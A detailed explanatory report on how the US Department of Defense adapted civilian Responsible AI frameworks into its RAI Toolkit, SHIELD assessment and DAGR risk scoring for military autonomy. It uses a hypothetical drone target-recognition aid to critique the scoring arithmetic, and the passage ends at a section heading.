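# Civilian responsible AI frameworks in defence and the assurance of military autonomy

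## What did defence borrow, and what is autonomy assurance?

Autonomy assurance is the use of evidence to justify confidence that a military system that does part of its task without a person will do what it should, and avoid what it should not, in a stated setting. For decades, armed forces have used safety engineering, testing and formal approval to assure aircraft, missiles and ships' reactors. Since about 2020 some of them, led by the United States, have added civilian methods called Responsible AI (RAI) frameworks, which standards bodies, companies and researchers wrote for AI in general. These frameworks are sets of principles, questions and tools for finding and reducing the harms and failures of an AI system over its life.

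A surveillance drone can carry a target-recognition aid. As the drone films the ground, software trained on labelled pictures draws a box around anything it classes as a military vehicle. An operator looks at the box and decides what to do. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (Associated Press, 2020) used systems that scan aerial imagery for targets as its example of what the principles would cover.

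A maker's test score is not enough to justify a commander in trusting the box. Suppose the maker reports that the software finds 95 of every 100 vehicles in its test pictures. Those pictures may all show one country in summer. The figure doesn't measure how often the software wrongly boxes a farm lorry, or how carefully the crew check its work. They may check every box in the first week and hardly any in the third. The software's mistakes may also look nothing like a person's. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, warned in *AI Principles* (2019) that AI errors can be very "dumb" by human standards and may have no clear cause. It gave the example of image classifiers that confuse things as unlike as a turtle and a rifle.

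### The terms

Test and evaluation (T and E) supplies most of the evidence for assurance. A test measures something under known conditions, and evaluation is the judgement people draw from the measurements. Engineers run developmental tests while they can still change the design. In operational tests, military users try the system under the most realistic conditions the testers can arrange.

Verification and validation (V and V) are different checks. Verification tests a system against its specification. If the contract requires nine trucks in ten at three kilometres, the tests must show that rate. Validation tests whether the system meets the actual need, and the Board wants this done "in the most realistic environment achievable". An aid can pass verification but fail validation because it performs poorly in snow, which the contract did not mention.

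US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, an autonomous weapon system can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends things such as targets, while a person makes the formal decision. The same recognition software could serve in any of these roles. It is decision support on a surveillance drone. It is part of a semi-autonomous weapon in the seeker of a missile that an operator has fired at a chosen column of tanks, and part of an autonomous weapon in a drone that circles until it detects a tank and then dives on it unprompted.

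A system can therefore have AI without autonomy, or autonomy without AI. The Board counted Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two American anti-radar drones of the 1980s that the Pentagon cancelled before full deployment, as autonomous weapons under the directive's definition, although they had no AI. The Sea Hunter, a submarine-hunting vessel that can carry AI, needed no senior review under the directive because it was unarmed when the Board wrote. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, describes two policy tracks in Washington as a result, one for AI ethics and one for autonomy in weapons, whereas many allies put both under military AI. The recognition aid on an unarmed drone falls on the ethics track, even if one of the boxes it draws leads to a strike within minutes.

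### The older military practice

System-safety engineers start from a hazard analysis. They list the ways a system could hurt people or damage equipment, judge how severe and how likely each would be, and then change the design, add a safeguard, or ask someone of suitable rank to accept the remaining risk. The American standard for this work, now MIL-STD-882E, was first issued in 1969.

Testing runs alongside procurement. Under the 2019 rules for a standard programme, as the Board described them, officials had to approve a system at Milestones A, B and C. Before Milestone A, planners compared possible solutions and drew up test plans; for an AI system, they already had to know where the data would come from and what the system may and may not do. Between A and B, developers tried out prototypes and checked whether the requirements were achievable and testable. Engineers then built the product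 and tested it against those requirements, while the services' own test organisations began early operational trials. After Milestone C, a limited number of systems underwent operational testing before a decision on full production. Lawyers separately reviewed any planned weapon purchase for consistency with the law of war. The Board conceded that the process was "byzantine in application", and the Pentagon was already preparing a faster route for software.

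The Board cited the nuclear navy as proof of what this culture can achieve, with more than 6,900 reactor-years of operation and no reactor accident. That record is probably a weak guide to machine learning. A reactor obeys physics that its designers can write down, whereas a recognition model learns its behaviour from training images, and no specification lists what it has learned.

The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, surveyed the Pentagon's AI testing for the Board and found that most of the existing processes and tools were designed without AI in mind. MITRE expected AI to be harder to evaluate than ordinary software because it depends so heavily on data and behaves partly at random. The department also lacked tools for validating machine-learning models. These were the gaps in 2019, and they partly explain why the Pentagon looked elsewhere for help.

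### Why a military would borrow

The simplest reason is that the Pentagon buys its AI from civilian companies. The Board wrote that much of the innovation in computing since the early 1980s has come from outside the traditional defence industry. For the first time in recent history, neither the Pentagon nor its usual suppliers controlled the advances or had favoured access to them. The private sector also held the data and intellectual property and employed the skilled people. A supplier that already documents its models for hospitals and banks can document them the same way for an air force at little extra cost.

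The Pentagon also wanted public trust, and had recently seen the consequences of lacking it. In June 2018, under protest from its staff, Google decided not to renew its contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The next month the Pentagon asked the Board, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, for a set of ethical principles. The Board's stated reasons for acting included building public confidence, improving relations with universities and industry, and helping democracies shape the norms for military AI before authoritarian states did.

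The need to operate with allies gave defence a further motive to borrow civilian frameworks. Stanley-Lockman argues that forces may be unable to operate together if they build their systems on different ethical and legal assumptions. The allies in that comparison agreed on most things and differed mainly in which civilian ideas about accountability and trust they brought into defence.

The Board acknowledged that the fit would be imperfect. It listed lethal stakes, secrecy and the risk of escalation among the things that set the Pentagon apart from other users of AI. It also listed deception, because a military may want a system that an enemy cannot predict, while most civilian guidance favours predictable behaviour. MITRE gave the example of companies that test a new model live on a share of their customers, a common practice that would expose soldiers to unnecessary risk in the field.

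### The five principles of 2020

The Board worked on its principles from July 2018 to October 2019. It held expert sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Participants included a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and a policy adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, though participants did not necessarily endorse the outcome. More than twenty generals, admirals and senior civilians cross-examined the draft. The Department of Defense adopted all five principles in February 2020, but its *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* words each one differently from the Board's version.

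| Principle | The Department's commitment (2020) | How the Board's text (2019) differed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for development, deployment and use | Responsibility extended to "outcomes"; no mention of care |
| Equitable | The Department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | The aim was to avoid bias that would inadvertently harm people |
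| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit | Only "technical experts" had to understand it |
| Reliable | Each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness in them for its whole life | "Robustness" stood in place of effectiveness |
| Governable | People can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, and the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences | The shut-off could be human or automatic, and the text named escalation as a danger |

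Some of these edits widen a duty. Changing "technical experts" to "relevant personnel", for example, would include the drone's operator. Other edits seem to narrow a duty, especially those that drop "outcomes" from the first principle and harm to people from the second.

The Board chose "equitable" over "fair", the usual word in civilian writing on AI, because of a Pentagon saying that fights should not be fair. It expected the principle to matter more in areas such as promotion than in combat, where the military already intends to harm its adversaries within the law.

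The principles give engineers little practical instruction. They include no figure for an acceptable level of bias and no test of whether an operator's understanding is "appropriate", so the methods had to come from elsewhere.

### The offices that turned principles into method

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was mainly responsible for supplying that method. In 2022 it absorbed the centre that had led the Pentagon's early AI work, and it produces policy, tools and training on responsible AI for the whole department. The CDAO's *Responsible AI* combines "justified confidence" in the technology with the aim of innovating faster than threats emerge. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into military use, drew up an early set of responsible AI guidelines and worksheets. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT and E) heads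 an office that oversees realistic testing independently of the programmes under test. All three belong to the Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War.

In November 2023 the CDAO released the RAI Toolkit, a voluntary online set of assessments and tools. The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists the toolkit's main sources as DIU's guidelines, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the IEEE 7000 standard.

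### The civilian tools

Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards institute, to produce a framework for AI risk. NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to any sector and any use. NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences.

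The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers the whole organisation: who answers for AI risk, who has had training, which AI systems the organisation owns and how it retires them safely. "Map" sets out the context of one system. For the drone aid, a team would record its purpose, its users, where it will fly, the limits of what it can recognise and how a person will oversee it. The team would then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025) summarises "Measure" as the methods for assessing and monitoring the risks. "Manage" directs resources to the risks identified in the earlier work. NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist, and users may carry them out in almost any order once the governing structure exists.

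NIST also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is for, and keeps doing it under the expected conditions;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attack and unexpected change, and fails gracefully when it must;
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them;
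- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal data and identity;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. The characteristics of trustworthiness can conflict, as when the most accurate model is also the hardest to interpret, and NIST leaves the choice between them to the user. It also sets no level of acceptable risk. It expects users to follow the established rules of their sector or, where none exist, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. This leaves military users with a lot to decide. A weapon endangers life by design, so someone in the armed forces has to decide whose life must be endangered, and in which circumstances, for it to count as a safety failure.

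No one can certify a product against the NIST framework. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, contrasts it with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that does allow certification, and with the European Union's AI Act, which is law. American agencies still increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline. It is less clear whether the framework makes systems more trustworthy, because NIST left the evaluation of its effectiveness to later work. A revision is in progress, according to a notice on NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

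The IEEE (2021), an international association of engineers, designed IEEE 7000 as a process for identifying the values that matter to people with a stake in a system, ranking them, and tracing each one into the system's requirements and design. If protection of civilians ranks high for the drone aid, one requirement might be that the software draw no box when its confidence falls below a set level, which a tester can check. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), includes a warning that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. The results also depend a good deal on whom the engineers consult, and the people who live under a drone's flight path are much harder to interview than its crew.

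Model cards, a more modest tool, were proposed by Google researchers in 2019. They are short documents that accompany a trained model and state its intended uses, the uses its makers advise against, and its measured performance under different conditions. A data card describes where a dataset came from, how people labelled it and what is missing. For the drone aid, a data card could show that every training picture was taken in summer, and a model card could break the 95 per cent down by season. Neither card is a test, and each is only as good as the measurements behind it. The CDAO planned to add templates for data, model and system cards to its toolkit later. For the measurements, it pointed users to the roughly 70 tools in its *RAI Tools List*, most of them open-source software from industry, which it offers as illustrations without endorsing them.

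## How does the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit work?

The RAI Toolkit is an online self-assessment questionnaire with links to software. A project team answers questions about its AI system, writes down what could go wrong, follows the links to tools that might help, and exports its answers as a file.

### From worksheets to a web app

The toolkit developed directly from worksheets in the RAI guidelines that DIU published in November 2021, 21 months after the Pentagon adopted its five principles. According to DIU's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*, vendors, programme managers and other officials used the worksheets to define the problem they wanted AI to solve and to check that a prototype matched the principles. DIU wanted a process that would work for many different programmes.

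In June 2022 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the RAI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided the work of applying the principles into 64 lines of effort. Teams across the department, including the armed services, were responsible for individual efforts, and the CDAO's responsible AI staff coordinated them. The toolkit was meant to hold the results. In *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, Johnson and Hanna (2024) call it the "organizing framework" that lets people find those results and use them together. Matthew Johnson was the toolkit's chief architect, and Michael Hanna was a naval intelligence officer.

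The CDAO announced the release of its *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) on 14 November 2023. It called this version a minimum viable product, the software industry's term for a first version with just enough in it to be useful. By February 2024 Johnson and Hanna had developed a version for NATO and were planning several more, including versions to support reviews under Directive 3000.09, for people who buy AI and for classified networks.

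They also planned versions for generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images), and the CDAO released one in December 2024. These systems need different questions because their output is harder to assess. A tester can say whether a box on a drone's video contains a military vehicle, but two good analysts may disagree about whether a chatbot's summary of an intelligence report is fair.

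*Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, September 2025) presents a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" that displays only the most essential questions. This may be an old feature under a new name, since the February 2024 slides describe a filter in almost the same words and the toolkit's guide offers a short "LITE" form with the same purpose.

The whole toolkit's name has also changed. By March 2025 the heading on the CDAO's *Privacy and Security* page was "Reliable AI Toolkit", which kept the initials. In February 2026 Tradewinds, the Pentagon's site for AI suppliers, still carried CDAO text about a "Responsible AI" toolkit that helps teams find "potential risks and ethical considerations". By August the CDAO had renamed it the AI Assurance Toolkit there and cut the words "and ethical considerations". In the questionnaire, the CDAO later changed a heading about reducing "Ethical/Risk Burdens" to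 "Design to Reduce Risk". On Tradewinds, the CDAO still promised alignment with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, so the change seems to be mostly in emphasis.

In August 2026 teams could reach the toolkit on networks cleared for public information (IL2, in the Pentagon's terms) and for sensitive but unclassified information (IL5). Other offices were still pointing people to it that summer. The CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* prompted organisations to consider whether they were using the toolkit well, and a Department of Defense cybersecurity guide tells readers to use the guide and the toolkit together. But the CDAO's *AI Assurance* page, where a visitor might have expected to find the renamed toolkit, contained only the words "Coming Soon".

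On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that existing programmes would continue and that public resources would move to a new website. It mentioned the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, which the office supports, but not the toolkit. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the new site listed only two officials, fewer than earlier versions had. An outsider can't easily tell who now maintains the toolkit.

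### Roles, filters and gates

A large AI programme involves too many specialists for one person to answer every item in the toolkit. The toolkit therefore includes a role matrix, a common device in civilian project management, that gives people one of five parts in each item. The "responsible" person does the work, and the "accountable" person gives final approval. "Supporting" people help with the work, "consulted" people must have a say before a decision, and "informed" people hear about it afterwards. Johnson and Hanna list nearly twenty roles that can fill these parts, from mission commander and programme manager to data steward and test specialist. Most follow job categories that the Pentagon already uses for its cyber workforce.

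Users can filter the questionnaire by role. A test specialist on the drone project would see the items on robustness but not those on contract terms. Other filters sort the items by ethical principle or by discipline. According to the CDAO, the matrix means a programme manager doesn't need to know everything about the programme or chase experts for answers.

The filters may hide a concern that falls between two specialists from both of them. In its guide to the toolkit, *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, the CDAO accepts that some teams will consist of one person holding several roles. That person may do a piece of work and also approve it.

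The CDAO recommends that a team deal with items labelled "GATE" before it moves to the next stage of development. A gate might concern performance, but the project usually has to decide what level is good enough, because the CDAO reasons that the project's own experts know what suits their case. The CDAO planned to add suggested benchmarks for common uses later.

The team exports its answers as a readable document or as a data file that colleagues can load and continue. The CDAO warned in its instructions for the web app that no responses were stored there, so the exported file was the only copy. By September 2025, it was recommending that users create accounts, save their projects online and share a workspace with their team.

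### The six steps of SHIELD

SHIELD, the toolkit's central assessment, is named after the initials of its six steps. The CDAO spreads these steps over seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. The roles in this table follow the CDAO's description of a formal Pentagon programme, and a project may divide the work differently.

| Step | Who mainly answers | What goes in | What record comes out |
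|---|---|---|---|
| Set foundations | Users, commanders, requirements owner, legal and policy experts | The military need, relevant laws, lessons from similar projects | Applicable rules with reasons, intended uses, a named owner of the risks |
| Hone operationalizations | Requirements owner, risk specialist, data staff | The foundations, possible harms, the training data | Measurable requirements, Statements of Concern, a data card |
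| Improve and innovate | Developers, programme manager, vendor | The concerns, suggested tools | A changed system, updated model and system cards |
| Evaluate status | Test specialists, users, cybersecurity staff | The built system and its benchmarks | Test results, evidence that training worked |
| Log for traceability | Programme manager, senior leaders | Test records, failures, complaints | Incident reports, audits, lessons for other projects |
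| Detect through monitoring | Operators, test specialists, data staff | Performance in the field, changes in use | Updated concerns, decisions to retrain, withdraw or retire |

The surveillance drone's target-recognition aid can illustrate the steps. The questions come from the CDAO, but the details of how the aid goes through the steps are invented.

**Set foundations.** The drone team first checks the records of similar projects and finds one in which a model trained in one climate failed in another. It looks up the relevant rules in Gamechanger, a searchable collection of the department's laws and policies, and names a senior official accountable for the ethical, legal and safety risks. It then writes down the intended use, to help a crew notice vehicles, and how much direct human control the aid needs.

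The CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* also has the team identify everyone with a stake in the system and map them by interest and influence. The crew are easy to consult, but when people are unavailable, such as farmers who live under the flight path, the team can look for someone else to represent their view. The farmers would have high interest but almost no influence. Since the CDAO says the purpose of managing stakeholders is "to promote project success", a team could follow these instructions in full and still give the farmers very little weight.

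**Hone operationalizations.** To "operationalize" a broad aim is to turn it into something a person can measure. For example, users say they need to find trucks in winter. The requirements owner turns this need into a function, drawing a box around each truck and showing a confidence level. Engineers then write a specification, such as detecting nine trucks in ten at three kilometres in snow.

At this stage the team also writes its Statements of Concern, which connect all the later steps. A Statement of Concern is a note of a sentence or two about a risk or an opportunity, with estimates of its impact and likelihood. (DAGR, the guide to risk, provides a way to score these.) The drone team might write three:

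- All the training pictures show one country in summer, so the aid may miss vehicles in snow. The likelihood and the impact are both high.
- Crews may stop checking the boxes after a few weeks of good results. The likelihood is high and the impact is high.
- The same software could mark ambulances, so that crews notice them sooner. This one is an opportunity.

The CDAO has the team prioritise each concern, propose ways to reduce it, and start planning how to measure whether they work. For the snow, the team could collect winter pictures and report winter results separately. The guide's summary of SHIELD puts listing the concerns in the first step, but in the questionnaire the team writes them in the second, after a risk assessment. The second step makes more sense, since a team can't name many risks before it has studied how the system will be used.

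The CDAO also asks which kind of error the team would rather avoid. Suppose 100 military vehicles appear in a winter trial and the software draws 120 boxes, 90 of them correct. Its recall, the share of real vehicles that it finds, is 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of boxes that are correct, is 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent. If the engineers raised the confidence required to draw a box, the software might draw only 84 boxes, 80 of them correct. Precision would rise to 95 per cent, but recall would fall to 80 per cent. The software would draw 26 fewer false boxes, some of which had been on farm lorries, but it would miss ten more military vehicles. The questionnaire requires the team to consider this choice but gives no rule for making it.

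Data staff record who collected and labelled the pictures, whether the labellers could know what each one showed, and whether the pictures are out of date. The team then considers whether AI suits the task or whether a tool without AI would do as well. An honest answer could end the project, and ending it at this stage would waste the least time and money.

**Improve and innovate.** The developers now work on the concerns by adding winter pictures and trying some of the tools linked in the questionnaire. The CDAO's guide also uses object detection as its example for this step. The CDAO suggests "competence estimation" as a way to meet part of the principle that AI should be governable. One method, out-of-distribution detection, compares a new picture with the training pictures and raises a warning if it differs too much. Another, uncertainty quantification, estimates how far to trust an answer,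 for example by training several models and checking whether their answers agree. With either method, the drone aid could show a warning over a snowfield instead of drawing a box as if the detection were reliable.

If a company supplies the software, much of this step concerns the contract. Under the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, the team checks that the contract gives the Pentagon the documents it needs and access to audit the model, and that both sides have agreed who is responsible if the system goes wrong. It also checks that someone has budgeted for monitoring, retraining, user training and eventual retirement. These are probably among the toolkit's most useful questions, because a customer has much less power to demand audit access after signing. The team keeps a traceability matrix, a table that links each version of the model to its verification and validation results.

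In the "Evaluate status" step, testers test the system's parts separately and then together. The CDAO lists bad weather and other natural disturbances, deliberate attacks, poisoned training data, gradual changes in the data and human error as problems to test for. It also suggests "red-teaming", in which friendly experts try to break the system. For swarms, testers should also test how the devices work together.

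The CDAO's list includes only one question about operational testing: has the team tested the system in an operational context on the operational hardware? For the drone, this would mean a flight over snow with a real crew and the software running on the aircraft's own computer. SHIELD does not explain how to design that flight, so it depends on the older practice of test and evaluation for its most important evidence. Under a separate item, the team checks whether its crew training succeeded.

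**Log for traceability.** Suppose the aid labels a snow plough as an armoured vehicle. The team needs a channel for the crew's report, a procedure for finding the cause and a record of which version made the mistake. The CDAO also includes protection for whistleblowers and, "if appropriate", a way for people the system has harmed to seek a remedy. The team sends its lessons and near misses to shared repositories, which future teams consult in their first step.

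**Detect through monitoring.** The aid is now in service. The CDAO has the team watch for falling performance, changes in the setting, unplanned uses, and crews losing their skill at spotting vehicles. The team should have a procedure for switching the system off or returning to an earlier version, and a plan for retiring it. If the squadron moves to a desert, the team should revisit its concerns and perhaps retrain the model. According to a note for weapon teams, an autonomous weapon can need a new senior review after a substantial change in its algorithms, targets or setting.

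The steps are less sequential than the acronym implies. In the final stage, the questionnaire goes from detecting to improving to logging, and a team that finds a serious new problem would have to return to the second step. The CDAO says the toolkit works best for projects that start using it early and return to it, though a team can start at any stage. A team that starts late can still answer the questions, but it may already have signed the contract and collected its data.

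### What is civilian in it, and what the Pentagon added

Most of the method would be familiar to people who manage AI risk at a bank or a hospital. The second step includes a question about whether an organisation's "policies, processes, procedures, and practices" for AI risk are in place and transparent, which follows the opening statement of NIST's Govern function almost word for word. The way the toolkit turns people's concerns into requirements, and then into tests, resembles IEEE 7000. The toolkit even includes a question about which definition of "fairness" suits the project, although the Defense Innovation Board had deliberately avoided that word in its principles.

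Johnson and Hanna explain that, to choose its material, the team identified the kinds of tool a project would need in order to follow the Constitution, executive orders, the five principles and international norms. The team also searched the market for existing tools, standards and methods. By comparing the two, it found where no suitable tool existed, and the CDAO could then try to build one.

Most of the tools on the list are open-source software, but the database also drew on commercial and government products. A red label marks the tools that the Pentagon is developing or acquiring for itself, which the CDAO expected to replace many of the others. The slides also group RAI tools by function: checklists, shared repositories, dashboards for senior leaders, documents such as model cards, and software that measures properties such as bias and reliability.

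A bias detector, for example, is a civilian tool that needs some adjustment. It divides test results into groups and compares the errors. A bank would group loan applicants by sex or race, while the drone team would group images by season, region and vehicle type. The team might find that the aid mistakes tractors in one province for military vehicles three times as often as elsewhere. The arithmetic is the same, but the bank already knows from law and experience which groups matter. The drone team has to work out its groups, and it needs enough labelled pictures of each.

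The Pentagon's additions mostly concern setting and authority. The roles include mission commanders, and the paperwork includes a concept of operations, which describes how a force will use the system. Teams consider effects on allies and treaties and look for ways to spare operators "moral injuries", the lasting distress that can follow taking part in something they believe was wrong. They also prepare documents that help with legal and cybersecurity reviews. DAGR adds political and economic factors to the technical ones, and it covers how a fault in one AI system can spread to others that depend on it.

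The toolkit's links to older engineering practice developed more slowly. In September 2025 Johnson listed a mapping to MIL-STD-882E, the system-safety standard, among the toolkit's additional features. In principle, such a mapping would let a safety engineer see which SHIELD answers belong in a hazard analysis, so the team would not have to write the same material twice.

### Does it slow the fighter down?

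In its summary of the toolkit, the CDAO rejects the objection that responsible AI impedes fighting forces. It says responsible AI brings "more fight" to the tactical edge. Soldiers use only equipment they trust, it argues, so if the checks create trust, more AI will reach the battlefield.

Johnson and Hanna argue that a crew with good grounds to rely on its software can worry less and concentrate on the mission. They add that a clear process removes doubts that would otherwise delay adoption, and that shared methods make it easier to work with allies. They also count slowness as a risk, because an adversary may move faster. The CDAO's guide adds that if a project comes under sudden scrutiny, the team will already have the documents to show that it took care.

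The argument for the toolkit is strongest when a check finds a fault early. Discovering that a dataset lacks winter pictures is far less disruptive at a desk than in the middle of a deployment. The argument is weaker when the toolkit's questions lead a team to conclude that AI is wrong for the task, or that the system needs another year. The toolkit has then slowed the programme, and its supporters have to show that the delay was worthwhile.

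Evidence could help settle the matter, and Johnson and Hanna listed "empirical tracking" of the effect on mission success among the toolkit's priorities. A web app that kept no copy of users' answers was poorly suited to such tracking. Accounts with saved projects would make it easier.

There is also some tension between building trust and measuring whether it is justified. In the development stage, the CDAO has teams measure users' "justified confidence", decide whether it is acceptable, and consider whether it can be increased. The same passage has no question about whether confidence is too high, though an earlier item covers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking. A drone crew that had stopped checking the system's output would report high confidence, which the team would need to lower.

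## Can the toolkit's risk score support decisions about lethal force?

A team can use the Department of Defense's voluntary *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* to score the likelihood and impact in a Statement of Concern. The team scores each risk, adds the scores, and passes part of the total on to any connected system. This simple arithmetic can be badly misleading for weapons, because a risk of killing the wrong person gets the same low score whether the chance is one in six or one in a million.

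These scores could bear on decisions about weapons. Johnson and Hanna wanted the toolkit to offer a way to show, in the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, that a weapon matched the Pentagon's ethical principles. In their design, a DAGR assessment starts the SHIELD process.

### How DAGR produces a score

The team sorts its risks into six factors: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability (STOPES). The Department extended PEST, a business checklist covering the political, economic, social and technological conditions around a plan. The breadth is useful because a drone team would consider its supplier's finances and its allies' reactions as well as its software. But none of the factors is specifically about killing or injuring people. For example, the aid might mark a farm lorry as a military vehicle, and a strike might follow. The team could file that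 risk under technology (a system operating incorrectly), operations (legal and ethical trouble), politics (international relations) or sustainability, which includes "human security". The choice changes the totals because the team adds up the scores within each factor.

Two weeks after the toolkit's release, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre, prepared a workshop on it for contractors who wanted to work with the CDAO. One of the four practice cases was the automatic recognition of hostile forces in war zones. The other three were software for screening job applicants, setting health insurance rates and answering veterans' questions about benefits. Each group had 15 minutes to discuss a societal, political, economic or sustainability topic, and was to consider technical and operational issues if time allowed. Participants could therefore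 have finished the war-zone case without discussing whether the software recognises the right people, although a short exercise is a poor guide to how a weapons team would work.

The Department recommends doing the work in the order of a second list, DISARM: data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation. Data comes first because mistakes in collecting, cleaning or labelling it affect everything built on it. The drone team would deal with its summer-only pictures before adjusting the model, and would return to the data later. This is sound engineering advice, though it doesn't affect the scores. The CDAO also suggests considering the DISARM order when ranking risks, and using that ranking to decide which incidents to handle first. The order is less suitable for this purpose, because a weapon that is picking the wrong targets has a model operation problem, which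 comes last on the list.

Before scoring, the assessors decide what they will count as an extreme, major, modest or minor consequence. They then place each risk in one of four probability bands: very unlikely (about 0–20 per cent), unlikely (21–50), likely (51–80) or very likely (81–100). A table gives a score for each combination of probability and consequence. In the Department of Defense's example, a likely risk with an extreme consequence scores 12. The team then chooses to accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid the risk, and scores it again. If the risk is now very unlikely but its consequence is still extreme, the new score, called the residual risk, is 4. Both scores are consistent with numbering the bands and the consequences from 1 to 4 and multiplying them, in which case scores would run from 1 to 16.

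The team adds the scores within each factor. In one of the Department's examples, three technological risks score 1, 3 and 3, so the factor sum is 7.

The toolkit also includes a calculation for systems that depend on each other. Suppose the drone's recognition aid feeds a second program that recommends targets. The team estimates, as a percentage, how strongly the first system influences the second, multiplies the first system's residual sums by that percentage, and adds the results to the second system's sums. In the Department's example, a social sum of 7 and an influence of 30 per cent add 2.1 to the second system's social sum. If each system influences the other, the team does the calculation in both directions, and the percentages may differ.

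The Department is right that faults spread between systems and that a list of separate risks can miss this. But 2.1 is not a probability or a number of casualties, and it doesn't correspond to any band. DAGR also has no method for estimating the 30 per cent. If the targeting program accepts every box that the aid draws, it takes on all of the false ones, not 30 per cent of them. The sums can also only rise. A second sensor that checks the first should make a strike safer, but the arithmetic treats it as another source of risk. The team's only remedy is to leave out the transferred amount, which the Department allows it to consider.

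### One error in a hundred

Suppose an autonomous attack drone misidentifies its target in 1 per cent of engagements. A misidentification could kill civilians, so the assessors rate the consequence as extreme. For a single engagement, they rate a misidentification as "very unlikely", and the risk scores 4.

The chance of at least one error grows over a campaign. If engagements are independent, the chance of completing *n* of them without an error is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

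| Engagements counted | Chance of at least one misidentification | DAGR band | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Very unlikely | 4 |
| 10 | 9.6% | Very unlikely | 4 |
| 50 | 39.5% | Unlikely | 8 |
| 100 | 63.4% | Likely | 12 |
| 500 | 99.3% | Very likely | 16 |

Every row describes the same drone. Its risk leaves the lowest band after about 22 engagements and reaches the highest after about 160. DAGR has no rule for choosing the row, because the Department asks for the probability of an event without specifying a period, number of uses or fleet size. Two honest teams could therefore give this weapon scores of 4 and 16, and a manager who wanted the lower score could get it by calculating the probability per engagement.

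Independence is a simplification, since a recognition model's errors tend to cluster. At the other extreme, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the whole campaign takes place in conditions the model was not trained on, and that it then misidentifies all 500 targets. The average number of errors is still five, but the chance of at least one error drops to 1 per cent. The score therefore returns to 4, although the possible harm is far greater.

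Safety engineers know about the exposure problem. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), an instruction for staff at Air Force test facilities, warns that hazard probability is "without meaning" unless an analyst ties it to a specific exposure period. It requires analysts to state the period in hours, events or years of service.

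### The sample rule for acceptable risk

The Department of Defense leaves the threshold for acceptable risk to the people in charge, but DAGR includes a sample rule with three conditions. Every risk must score below 6, the sum for each factor must be below 30, and there must be zero risk of harm to people and the environment. No weapon can meet the last condition. Weapons exist to harm people, and even if the team counts only civilians and its own side, no missile brings the risk to zero. Nor does any lorry. (The Department's wording is awkward, and a reader could take it to mean that scores below 6 guarantee zero harm. That would be worse, since an extreme consequence with a 20 per cent chance scores 4.)

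A weapons team would presumably drop the impossible condition and keep the other two. Suppose its drone has seven technological risks, each with an extreme consequence and a 20 per cent chance of happening. Each risk scores 4, below the limit of 6, and together they score 28, below the limit of 30. The drone therefore passes, although the chance that at least one of the seven disasters happens is about 79 per cent if they are independent. A second system with 30 technological risks, all minor and very unlikely, scores 1 point for each and fails with a total of 30.

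This happens because DAGR adds ordinal scores, which put risks in order without measuring the distance between them. Adding them assumes that one "extreme" consequence is as bad as four "minor" ones, but the Department gives no reason to think so. If it had numbered the consequences 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, their order would be the same, but the drone would score 7,000 and the second system 30. The choice of numbers can therefore reverse which system scores as riskier. Multiplying two ranks to produce each score has the same flaw.

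The sum also depends on how finely a team divides its risks, so a more careful team can get a worse score. For example, listing missed vehicles in snow, in fog and at dusk as three risks might add 12 points, while listing "poor visibility" once might add 4.

### The older scale

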